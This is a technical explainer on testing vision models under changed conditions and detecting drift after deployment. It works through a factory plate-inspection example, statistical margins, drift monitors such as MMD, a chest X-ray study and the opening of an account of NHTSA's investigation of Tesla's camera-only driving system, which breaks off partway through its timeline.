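Effective robustness is more useful to researchers than to the factory. It shows whether a training method adds anything beyond higher ordinary accuracy, but the number of scratched plates that reach customers depends on the model's actual accuracy under shift. Training can lower that accuracy and still produce a model with positive effective robustness. Taori and colleagues found that models trained to resist tiny pixel changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on neighbouring video frames. Yet for ResNet-50 networks, such training lowered accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points on average. They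 therefore also report relative robustness, which is accuracy under shift after the special training minus accuracy before it.

The curve may also fit badly. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that ordinary accuracy strongly predicts accuracy under many shifts, but predicts it less well for some artificial distortions and for tissue images.

The term "effective robustness" can cause confusion because at least one 2026 paper uses it for a ratio. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) divides accuracy under shift by ordinary accuracy, and points out the clash with the older definition. By this ratio, A scores 0.96 and B scores 0.90, which reverses their order in the table. The same reversal happened with real models. Ponnock's ratio rose with training time, with a correlation of +0.978, but under the older definition the correlation was between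 −0.56 and −0.85. It helps to check each paper's formula before comparing "effective robustness" across papers.

### Why a small drop can mislead

A bad model has little to lose. One that answers "pass" for every plate has a drop of zero.

*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem in trajectory prediction, the task of forecasting where road users will go next. They took about 45,000 driving scenes and held back three kinds in turn: scenes crowded with irrelevant road users, scenes with more safety-relevant interactions, and scenes with unusual road layouts. Their simplest model received only the car's own past movement, with no map or other traffic. They measured the error in the final position, using the best of six guesses. On the unusual layouts, the simple model's error fell from 8.0 to 7.7 metres, while the error of Wayformer, a much stronger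 model, rose from 2.7 to 2.9 metres. The simple model's error was still more than two and a half times as large as Wayformer's.

Navarro and colleagues therefore score quality and stability separately. Each score divides a reference error by the model's own error, so higher is better. For quality, the reference is the simple model's error. For stability, it is the error of the same model when the scenes are split at random. They combine the ratios for familiar and held-back scenes as follows, and average the result over five measures of error:

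score = √(ratio on familiar scenes × ratio on held-back scenes)

The table averages their published scores over the three kinds of shift.

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Simple model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The simple model ranks last for quality but first for stability. AutoBot is the least stable, yet it had the fewest predicted collisions. Its forecast came within 25 centimetres of another road user's real path in 3.2% of the safety-relevant scenes, which was a 45% increase but still below Wayformer's 6.6%. The quality and stability scores both depend on the reference, and Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one is difficult.

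### Comparing the same image before and after a change

The factory photographs the same plates in several conditions, so it can compare the model's answers plate by plate. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this paired evaluation and sorts the results into five outcomes.

| Outcome | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
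| Harmful flip | Right | Wrong |
| Correction | Wrong | Right |
| Persistent error | Wrong | The same wrong answer |
| Changed error | Wrong | A different wrong answer |
| Retained correctness | Right | Right |

The factory's model cannot make a changed error because it chooses only between "pass" and "defect". The drop in accuracy is the share of harmful flips minus the share of corrections. If accuracy on 300 plates falls from 97% to 94%, the cause could be 9 harmful flips and no corrections, or 18 harmful flips and 9 corrections. The model's answers are much less stable in the second case.

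Pairing also makes a real drop easier to tell from chance. Suppose a dusty lens causes 12 harmful flips and 3 corrections among the 300 plates. The 3-point drop has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points, so dust has probably done some harm. If each condition used a different set of 300 plates, the margin would be about 3.3 points, and the same drop could easily be luck.

A change in confidence can matter even when every answer stays the same. Suppose the line sends a plate to an inspector whenever the model's confidence is below 0.8. If dust lowers the confidence of a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.6, accuracy does not change, but an inspector now has to check the plate. Wei and colleagues show that you can't always tell, even from the counts of all five outcomes, how many accepted right answers became accepted wrong ones. The factory should therefore keep every answer and confidence value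 for each plate, as well as the totals.

These records can also help the team choose which objects to photograph in a new condition. Wei and colleagues ran 44 classifiers on images with 18 software distortions and ranked the images by each classifier's average confidence in the correct label. Under mild changes of light and exposure, the 20% of images with the lowest average confidence contained 67% of the failures on photographs of a screen and 45% of those on photographs of prints. A random 20% of images would contain about 20% of the failures. Ranking by confidence on the undistorted images captured 58% and 36%. In the most extreme print conditions, the ranking by average confidence was barely better than chance. Because the method selects hard images, their error rate can't be used to estimate the overall error rate.

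### How many images a cell needs

A score from a limited number of images is only an estimate. If a model is right on a share p of n images, the usual 95% margin is:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

At 95% accuracy and 300 images, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many images. With the 60 plates per cell that the factory planned, the margin would be 5.5 points, too wide to tell a model with 95% accuracy from one with 91%.

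The formula fails when the model makes no mistakes, because it gives a margin of zero. If the true error rate is e, the chance of no errors in n images is (1 − e)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when e is roughly 3/n, so a team that sees no errors can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. To show that the rate is under 1%, the team needs about 300 images with no errors, or about 475 with one error.

The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, also works near 0% and 100%. Wan and Wang (2026) used it in *M3-Test* after two people checked 300 altered questions and found the meaning unchanged in all of them. The lower limit was 98.7%, slightly more cautious than the 3/n result because the interval allows for error in both directions.

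These calculations assume that the images are independent. Ten photographs of one plate under the same lamp are closer to one observation than to ten.

Researchers often don't report uncertainty. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) examined 221 papers from a 2023 medical imaging conference on outlining organs and other structures in scans. More than half did not assess the variability of their results, and only one gave confidence intervals. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) found that reliable intervals needed anything from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the task, the score and the method of averaging.

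The more cells a team tests, the more likely it is that at least one will score badly by chance. If each of 25 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 72%. Or suppose the model's true accuracy is 95% in each of the factory's 25 cells. With 60 different plates in each, the worst cell will score about 89% on average. The team should photograph fresh plates in that cell before acting on its score.

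*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses the Bonferroni correction for this, which in effect divides the permitted 5% by the number of comparisons. Sutariya and Petersen use a refined version, let the user set a minimum group size, and warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results. Such corrections also make real problems harder to detect, so a team shouldn't treat "no significant difference" as a pass.

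Pooling the cells is another way to reduce noise. *SureMap* (2024) notes that a pooled estimate can do well when groups are small, although it is biased unless every group has the same true error rate. That bias is dangerous for a release decision because it moves the worst cell's score towards the average.

### Combinations of conditions

A pedestrian detector may need far more cells than the factory's model. Six light levels, four kinds of weather, three distances and five skin-tone bands combine into 360 cells, or 108,000 images at 300 per cell.

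The team would need far fewer images if it covered only every pair of levels, as in the factory's plan. Software testers call such a set of tests a covering array. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example in which nine tests cover every pair for four factors with three, three, two and two levels. The pedestrian test needs at least 30 cells, because each of the six light levels has to appear with each of the five skin-tone bands. A 30-cell design would use 9,000 images, a twelfth of the full number. Each light level would still appear in five cells, so the team would have 1,500 images at that level.

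To save tests, the method leaves out many of the larger combinations of factors. It assumes that most failures involve only a few factors (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026, *TestifAI*). Suppose the detector fails only when the light is dimmest, the pedestrian is farthest away and the skin tone is darkest. Light, distance and skin tone have 90 combinations, and 30 cells can include at most 30 of them, so the test would probably miss this failure. It would also leave 330 of the 360 full cells untried.

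Wan and Wang measured how much such shortcuts can miss. They tested four models on 1,500 questions about pictures, using all 400 combinations of 20 changes to the picture and 20 changes to the wording. The two Qwen models failed at least one combination on 26% to 29% of the questions for which they had passed every single-change test. They failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on those questions, so an average would hardly have shown the problem. About 90% of the failures recurred when rerun, so most were not random.

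They then compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 combinations:

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Share of affected Qwen questions found |
|---|---|
| Every pair of levels at least once | 53–57% |
| The strongest changes first | 65–68% |
| An order learned from other models' failures | About 80% |

These percentages may not apply to pedestrians, because one of the two changes in each combination was to wording and the models were fairly small. Still, a team with results from earlier models should probably start with the cells where those models failed.

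A team can also predict the missing cells. If two changes act independently and leave accuracies of 90% and 80%, both together should leave 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Changes often interact, so Arif and colleagues trained a second model on tests with one or two changes and used it to predict results for three or four changes. Across five tasks, its aggregate error was under 7%, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer model runs. That error is too large for a pass mark of 95%, but the predictions could help a team decide which cells to photograph.

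### From scores to a release decision

The factory's checklist still needs pass marks, and they should be based on the harm errors cause. Suppose 1% of plates have scratches and customers accept one scratched plate in 1,000. The model may then miss at most 10% of scratched plates, so the pass mark is finding 90% of them. The team should write this down before it runs the test, because if it sees a score of 88% first, it will be tempted to lower the pass mark to 85%.

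The rule should also state how much evidence a pass requires. To show with 95% confidence that the model finds at least 90% of scratches, the factory needs 29 scratched plates with no misses, 46 with one miss or 61 with two. The planned 30 scratched plates per cell are enough only if the model misses none. Even a model that finds 98% of scratches would miss at least one of the 30, and so fail, 45% of the time. With 61 plates and two misses allowed, it would pass 88% of the time.

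| Test result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The model passes every cell within the operating conditions | Release it and monitor it |
| It fails in a condition that the factory can prevent or detect | Narrow the operating conditions |
| It fails, but nearly always with low confidence | Send low-confidence plates to an inspector |
| It fails with high confidence in conditions that the factory cannot avoid | Do not release it |

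Narrower operating conditions need a physical or automatic control to enforce them, such as a blind over the window or a light meter that stops the line below 300 lux, because a written warning in the manual will do little when staff are busy.

A fallback to a human inspector needs its own test, which should measure both the errors among the answers the system accepts and the number of plates it sends to the inspector. If the model's confidence is too low on 2% of 10,000 plates a day, the inspector has 200 to check. If a dusty lens raises that to 20%, the inspector has 2,000, which take more than eight hours at 15 seconds each.

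### An applied case: stopping at a stop sign

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology based a pass mark on what a car has to do. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a simulated car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h) and has to recognise it in time to stop. With speed in km/h, reaction time in seconds and distance in metres, the formula is:

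stopping distance = speed × reaction time ÷ 3.6 + speed² ÷ (250 × friction)

This gives a stopping distance of about 26 metres on dry asphalt with a reaction time of one second, and the researchers set the limit at 25.55 metres. They ran five standard detectors on each view of the sign, counted any confidence below 0.20 as zero and averaged the results. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within the stopping distance, and not fall below 0.75 after that.

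The first experiment had 972 scenarios, with three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction, and four degrees of obstruction. Among the weather and light conditions, fog and low sun did the most harm. On one rainy night, with a parked ambulance partly hiding the sign, average confidence was close to zero at 25.55 metres from the sign. It rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 and passed 0.75 only at about 12.5 metres.

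The team also made two drives in a real car, with a person standing partly in front of the sign. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign at the stopping distance of 19 metres, so agreement between detectors doesn't prove that they are right. The average reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres.

The rule is probably too lenient in rain, because the researchers used the dry-road distance in every simulated scenario. By their formula, the car could need 51 metres on wet asphalt. The rule also relies on confidence, which may not match accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator simplifies weather and leaves out motion blur, and that the real drives support the results only in a general way. Because they tested every combination of levels in the first experiment, they had too many scenarios to add more factors or finer steps.

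They propose using such results to define operating conditions, which might have to be strict. If the detectors recognise a sign only 12.5 metres away on a rainy night, then by the same formula a car with a one-second reaction time can stop in time on wet asphalt only at about 20 km/h or less. A developer who finds that speed impractical would have to keep the car off the road on rainy nights until a better camera or detector passes the same test.

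## How concept drift arises after deployment and how it is detected

A deployed model can pass every test and make many more mistakes a month later, even though nobody has changed it. The objects being photographed, the camera or the labelling rule may have changed. Engineers call any such change over time drift. In concept drift, the correct label for the same image changes. Teams usually have to watch for changes in the images too, because both kinds of change often happen together.

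### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, distinguish four courses that drift can take.

| Course | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | A new situation replaces the old one at once | A hospital switches to a new scanner, or a factory lowers its scratch limit |
| Gradual | Old and new images arrive mixed together for a while | A shop sells its old packets alongside the redesigned ones |
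| Incremental | Conditions slide smoothly from one state to another | A lamp fades over a year |
| Recurring | An earlier situation comes back | Low winter sun returns every December |

Some changes are harder to classify than the new scanner, which changes only the images, or the new scratch limit, which changes only the labels. Redesigned packaging is normally a covariate shift for a checkout camera, because the new packet looks different but holds the same crisps. But if the manufacturer swaps the colours of two flavours, the correct label for a green packet too blurred to read changes, which is concept drift.

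A new disease can change both images and labels. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) note in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* that hazy patches in both lungs were uncommon on chest X-rays before March 2020, then rapidly became more common with COVID-19. For a model that names the cause of such patches, the right answer by April 2020 was often "COVID-19", a disease unknown in 2018. In pathology, *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* lists new stains, scanner upgrades and emerging disease variants among the causes of drift.

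*Diagnosing Concept Drift with Visual Analytics* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) includes more mundane cases from practitioners. One who worked on quality control for the computer maker Inventec said his algorithm had rejected good motherboards because a new batch had a different board height. Another traced months-old errors to a camera that somebody had moved to another angle, a problem that didn't call for retraining the model.

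The pattern of drift over time affects how easy it is to notice. If a lamp loses 1% of its light every week, each week's photographs look almost the same as the last week's, but after a year only 59% of the light remains. A monitor that only compares each week with the one before may never raise an alarm, so the team should also keep a fixed reference from the time of release. When drift is recurring, a fixed reference can cause false alarms. One collected in June will set off an alarm every winter, even if the model handles winter light well.

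### Training on earlier data and testing on later data

A team with dated images can estimate before release how quickly its model will lose accuracy. The factory could train a model on photographs from January to June and score it separately on July, August and each later month. It could then move the training cutoff to July and repeat the process to check that one unusual month did not produce the result.

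If the factory relabels all its old photographs under today's scratch limit, it removes the concept drift from the test. To measure how a rule change affects a deployed model, the factory should train the model on the labels in force before the cutoff and score it on the labels in force afterwards.

Holzinger and Colletti used their century of school portraits to compare how quickly different networks lose accuracy at predicting whether a pupil was male or female. Averaged over the training cutoffs, their medium and large convolutional networks, which build up an answer from small patches of the image, scored about 92.8% on unseen portraits from the training period and about 79% on portraits from later years. A small network with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours fell only from 69.3% to about 62%. Nine networks that other developers had pretrained on large image collections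 lost between 7.9 and 10.4 percentage points when Holzinger and Colletti trained only a final layer and left the rest unchanged.

Their explanation is that the best networks learn the details that most sharply distinguish the sexes in one era, and that those details are the first to stop doing so as hairstyles and clothing change. Maps of the pixels that most influenced each answer are consistent with this, since the convolutional network relied mostly on the eyes while the simple network used the whole picture. But the networks also differed in size, so the type of network may not account for all of the difference.

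Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust later. That is true if robustness is measured by points lost, but the convolutional networks were still about 17 points more accurate than the small model on later years. The accuracy curves crossed only when the gap between training and test years was so long that every model was close to guessing. A team choosing a model should compare later accuracy, rather than points lost, over the period it expects to use the model.

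### Ageing models and harder data

A fall in accuracy on later images doesn't prove that the model has aged, because the later images may be harder for any model. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate the two by comparing the old model with one trained on the later period:

share of accuracy kept = old model's accuracy on later data ÷ accuracy of a model trained on that later data

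In one test on the school portraits, a model trained on portraits from around 1970 scored about 99% on its own period and about 77% on the years that followed. The second score was about 90% of what up-to-date models reached on those later years, so the up-to-date models must have scored about 86%. By this calculation, roughly 13 of the 22 lost points came from harder portraits and only 9 from the model's age. The calculation depends on the up-to-date models being good ones. If they had too few training images, it would wrongly attribute the effect of that shortage to harder portraits.

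When classifying land use in satellite photographs, a model with standard training fell from 31.9% accuracy to 25.7% on photographs from later years. Iovine and colleagues also measured how long a model stays usable after its updates stop. On average, it kept at least 60% of the attainable accuracy for 5.1 years. With scores this low, that means being right about one time in five, so a product would need a much stricter limit and would reach it sooner.

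Some models degrade far faster. In *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025), detectors of AI-generated faces fell to random guessing within three time steps as new generators appeared, although this is a special case because the generators improve so quickly. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found some degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but warns that this is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will degrade. The combinations came from several fields, and the figure does not measure how much each model degraded.

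Time-ordered tests can only replay changes that have already happened, so they won't prepare the factory for its first change of scratch limit.

### From photographs to an alarm

After release, most monitoring must work without ground truth, so it looks for changes in the images. Comparing raw pixels is seldom useful, because moving a plate by a centimetre changes thousands of them. A network therefore reduces each image to a feature vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers describing its content. Kore and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and rebuild it, which turned each X-ray into 512 numbers. They also tried the classifier's outputs, one for each of 14 findings such as pneumonia.

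The monitor then sorts the vectors into two windows. The reference window holds vectors from a period when the team knew the model was working, and the recent window holds the latest ones. A longer recent window makes the comparison more reliable but takes longer to fill.

A common way to measure the difference between the windows is maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It applies a fixed function φ to every feature vector, which turns it into a longer list of numbers, and compares the averages:

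MMD² = ‖average of φ over the reference window − average of φ over the recent window‖²

The double bars stand for the length of the difference. Suppose the only feature is brightness, and three reference plates have values of 4, 5 and 6 while three recent ones have 2, 5 and 8. Both averages are 5, so comparing average brightness shows no change. If φ lists the brightness and its square, the averages of the squares are 25.7 and 31, and MMD² is about 28 because brightness varies more among the recent plates.

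In practice φ is usually far too long to write out. Programs get the same answer from a similarity score k, which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If nothing has changed, old images resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the terms cancel. Yang and colleagues used a relative, the energy distance, which replaces similarity with plain distance. If A is the average distance between an old and a new image, and B and C are the average distances within each window, then:

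energy distance = (2A − B − C) ÷ 2A

It is 0 when the distributions match, and 0.2 for the six plates above.

Two windows will never match exactly, so the monitor needs a threshold. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, set one by shuffling. They pooled 200 reference X-rays with 200 recent ones, divided the 400 at random into two new groups of 200, and calculated MMD again. They repeated this 999 times. If the real value is larger than nearly all the shuffled values, chance is a poor explanation for it:

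p = (1 + number of shuffles with at least the real value) ÷ 1,000

An alarm set to trigger at p < 0.05 will go off by chance in about one check in twenty, so a factory that checks weekly should expect two or three false alarms a year.

MMD treats the images in a window as independent, but consecutive frames of the same plate are not. It also can only detect changes that the feature vectors preserve. Badea and colleagues shortened their vectors to 64 numbers, then deliberately introduced a change that those numbers did not capture, and the detector raised no alarm in six attempts.

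### A classifier that tells old images from new

Another method is to train a second classifier to tell which window an image came from. The team labels the reference photographs "old" and the recent ones "new", trains the classifier on half of each, and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier will be right about half the time, no better than guessing. On 200 test photographs, half of them old, its accuracy will rarely exceed 57% by chance alone.

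This works because, as Hinder and colleagues explain, drift is statistical dependence between the data and time. If a program can predict a photograph's date better than chance, the photographs have changed. An engineer can also look at the images that the classifier most confidently calls "new" and may see that they all show a smear in the same corner. The method needs enough images to train on, and it assumes that no irrelevant feature reveals the date. A date stamp or a new file format would produce near-perfect accuracy even if the factory's plates had not changed.

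The old-or-new classifier can also help estimate the model's current accuracy. If the two windows are the same size and the classifier gives an old photograph a 0.8 probability of being new, photographs like it are about four times as common now as before (0.8 ÷ 0.2). Weighting each labelled old photograph by its own ratio gives an estimate of accuracy on today's photographs. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that this reweighting assumes that P(Y|X) has stayed the same. It also needs old photographs that resemble the new ones, since no weight can make up for a missing condition.

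### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The model's confidence gives a quicker estimate of its accuracy. If the model is well calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy. Suppose it labels 800 recent plates with a confidence of 0.98 and 200 with 0.70. It should be right on about 784 of the first group and 140 of the second, or 92.4% of all the plates. If its accuracy is usually 97%, this lower estimate is a reason to inspect the line.

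This method needs no reference window and gives a number that a manager can understand, but it makes the strongest assumptions of all. The correct label for a given image must not have changed, and the model must still be well calibrated on the new images. That calibration is often in doubt, as with the winter detector that gave every answer a confidence of 0.95.

### The scratch that becomes a defect

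All these methods fail in the case of the factory that began rejecting scratches it used to accept. Suppose 8% of parts have such a scratch, and the model correctly passed all of them under the old rule.

| In 1,000 parts | Right under the old rule | Right under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 80 parts with newly rejected scratches | 80 | 0 |
| 920 other parts | 890 | 890 |
| All parts | 970, or 97% | 890, or 89% |

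Accuracy has fallen by eight points overnight, but the parts, lamps and camera are the same, so the distribution of photographs hasn't changed. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between old and new photographs stays near zero, a classifier trained to tell them apart is right half the time, and the model's average confidence is the same as before.

Even a better algorithm could not detect concept drift from the inputs alone if their distribution has not changed. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that anything a monitor calculates from the inputs alone is a function of those inputs, so the distribution of the result cannot change unless the input distribution does. When its experiments changed only the labels, every measure it tested stayed exactly the same. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) similarly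 proves that, for financial models, no combination of error scores computed from the inputs can beat chance when the input distribution is unchanged.

Monitors sometimes catch concept drift, but only when something visible changes with it. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls this mixture drift. If a hospital adopts a new scanner and a new grading scale in the same week, the scanner will set off the alarm. Engineers who then adjust the model to the new images may think they have solved the problem, even though half the labels they use are out of date.

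### Fresh ground truth

The factory needs to measure a small number of recent parts and label them under the current rule. If it checks 200 parts chosen at random and raises an alarm when the model makes 11 or more mistakes, a model that is still 97% accurate will trigger a false alarm less than 5% of the time. A model that has fallen to 89% accuracy will make about 22 mistakes, and the check will catch it more than 99% of the time.

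Smaller losses take longer to show. One way to find them is to add up the shortfall week by week:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + usual accuracy − this week's accuracy − allowance)

With an allowance of 2 points for ordinary variation and an alarm above 10, a fall from 97% to 89% adds 6 points a week and sets off the alarm in the second week. A fall to 93% adds only 2 points a week and takes six weeks. Iovine and colleagues used a similar running total to find when ageing becomes evident. (Weekly accuracy from a small sample will bounce around, so the allowance should depend on the sample size.)

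The people who label the sample must know about the new rule. If an inspector keeps using the old limit out of habit, the audit will report 97% and miss the model's mistakes. The sample also has to include parts that the model passed with high confidence, because the factory ships those without further inspection. In radiology, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists should read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. This finds missed disease, but not healthy patients whom the AI has flagged.

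Even a regular audit can become inaccurate when the mix of patients changes. Suppose a model raises false alarms on 8% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women every month because that used to be its mix of patients. The audit gives a false alarm rate of 9.2%. If the mix reverses, the real rate is 18.8%, but the audit still gives 9.2%. Kore and colleagues use a case like this to argue that hospitals should monitor the images even when they have labels, since detecting a shift would let the auditors know to change their sample.

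When a rule is revised, the easiest safeguard is probably advance notice rather than a statistical test. The quality department knows the date of the change beforehand and could tell the people who run the model.

### Chest X-rays during COVID-19

Images can also change without reducing a model's accuracy. Kore and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. They compared pairs of 500-image windows, each drawn from a 30-day period, with 30 days between the two periods. When the pandemic reduced patient visits, they lengthened the periods to get enough images.

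The combined monitor, which used both the autoencoder's features and the classifier's outputs, raised an alarm after COVID-19 arrived and again after the first wave ended, each time with a delay. The classifier's average AUROC over the 14 findings barely changed over the same period.

The pandemic may still have harmed the model. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the stable score shows only that the model ranked the older findings about as well as before. An average over 14 findings can also hide a change in one of them, and in simulated shifts the scores for single findings moved more than the averages did. The labels treated as correct came from a program that extracted them from radiologists' reports, and the pandemic may have affected those reports too. The alarm correctly detected that the patients had changed, but a doctor reading the scans that spring would probably have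 noticed the change without it.

The same study shows that a monitor can miss much smaller changes. Kore and colleagues replaced part of the recent window with images from one patient group and checked whether this triggered an alarm. With 4,000 images in each window, replacing 5% with images from patients aged 18 to 35 triggered one, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. Detecting an increase in male patients took 4,000 images and a 40% replacement, and with 500 images the monitor never came close to an alarm. A small clinic might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays. The researchers could not fully explain why some groups were harder to detect, and they warn that a monitor could protect some patients better than others.

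### Alarms about changes that do no harm

Badea and colleagues built changes to a network's features that could not do any harm. In the networks they tested, the last layer computes 18 outputs as weighted sums of 1,024 features. Because there are so many more features than outputs, the features can be altered in ways that cancel out in every sum. The researchers made six such alterations, which moved the outputs by less than one part in a trillion. An MMD monitor on the features raised an alarm for all six, while an MMD monitor on five of the outputs raised none.

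They then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, including blur, noise and changes of brightness, and tested two models on each. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%, compared with 3% to 7% when nothing had changed. Yet in 22 of the 60 cases, the model's confidence matched its accuracy better than before.

The output monitor, which measures how far the predicted probabilities have moved, best predicted the rise in the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. It predicted the loss of AUROC less accurately than guessing the average loss, and the feature monitor predicted that loss best. The output monitor is therefore not the better choice in general, and a team has to decide which kind of harm it cares about before it picks a monitor.

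Both models were mediocre, with AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714, below the 0.75 that the study's plan required, and software made all the changes to the images. The main result held for two better models, but the reverse failure also occurred. When the researchers deliberately shifted these models' outputs, the feature monitor missed all six shifts, including the larger ones that worsened the Brier score and triggered the output monitor.

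### Counterfactual model testing

After an alarm, the team needs to know how accurate the model is now and whether a repair would be worthwhile. Leest and colleagues studied this problem in October 2026, using tables of customer data instead of images. One of their models predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. If the records show a sudden drop in listening, customers may be losing interest, or a fault may have entered zeros for people who listen as much as ever. The records look similar in both cases, but only the customers who have lost interest are more likely to leave.

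The table gives the average error of two existing methods for estimating the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. Reweighting assumes that the customers have changed. Optimal transport assumes that the way their data is recorded has changed, and it gives each new record the label of a similar old one.

| What really changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
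| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The recording | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption held. When it didn't, the estimate was worse than assuming that nothing had happened.

Their method, counterfactual model testing, treats recording faults and changes in the customer mix separately. It first uses the system's logs to identify the recording fault, for example that 60% of customers' ages are missing. It then reproduces the fault in old data with known answers by deleting ages at the same rate. Next it reweights the old customers to match today's mix, using only the columns the fault hasn't affected. Running the model on the result estimates its current accuracy, and running it again without the fault estimates how much a repair would improve that accuracy. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating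 the two causes generally improved both estimates.

The factory could use the same idea to find out why its photographs look shinier. The cause may be a delivery of polished steel or a film of grease on the lens. The factory still has its test plates, with every scratch measured, so it can run them again. If the model does worse on the same plates, the lamps, the lens or the camera have changed, and cleaning the lens and repeating the run shows how much the repair helps. If the score is unchanged, the new steel is the more likely cause. Neither this test nor the original method will detect a change in the scratch limit unless somebody updates the labels.

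### What monitoring finds in practice

The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, runs 17 of its own algorithms on medical scans, more than 10,000 times a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes its checks, some of which are much simpler than MMD. An alert goes out when a scanner model first appears or a setting falls outside its previous range. Staff also count how often each algorithm runs. One week the count for an algorithm that maps nerve fibres in the brain fell to zero because somebody had renamed a series of scans. The images no longer reached the algorithm, so a drift test would have had none to compare.

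Three algorithms outline organs or other structures, and the clinic keeps the outlines after specialists correct them. This gives it fresh ground truth from work the specialists already do. These few examples of problems that monitoring caught are useful, but they don't show how many it missed.

Evidence on that point is scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 94 sources, of which 37 were academic and 57 were "grey" literature such as vendors' websites. Of the 78 that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported an offline or controlled one, and only nine evaluated monitoring in a live system.

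Of the 45 sources without an evaluation, 42 were grey literature, which includes product pages, and one would not expect a product page to report an experiment. Some of these tools may work well. But the figures that vendors publish, such as one company's claim to have monitored more than 10 billion predictions, measure how much people use a tool. A buyer would need to know how many real failures the tool caught, how late it caught them, and how many false alarms it raised. The review also covers every kind of machine learning, including chatbots, so its proportions may not hold for vision.

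Naveed and colleagues found that the tools do much more to detect problems than to explain or repair them. Concept drift was the least monitored property, covered by two of the 94 sources. A factory buying a monitoring product should therefore ask whether it accepts fresh labels, because without them the product cannot detect that the scratch limit has changed.

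## A deployed case: Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road. It relies on cameras alone. Since October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating crashes that happened in sun glare, fog or airborne dust while FSD was on. The investigation is still open, and NHTSA has not found a defect. NHTSA's documents are a rare public account of how a deployed vision system behaves in these conditions and which test results a regulator wants to see.

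### From cameras and radar to cameras alone

Until 2021, Tesla's cars had a forward-facing radar as well as cameras. Radar times the echoes of radio waves, which pass through fog and dust much better than light does. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving to cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the current stage of the investigation, Tesla also developed a degradation detection system then and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The system is meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. It is a form of monitoring, like the factory's weekly audit, but it has to raise an alarm within seconds rather than days.

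| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Tesla starts to drop radar and adds the degradation detector |
| 28 November 2023 | A Tesla using FSD kills a pedestrian |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla files its report of that crash with NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts work on an update to the degradation detector |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, citing four crashes and about 2.4 million cars |
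| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis, citing nine crashes and about 3.2 million cars |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 detailed requests for information |

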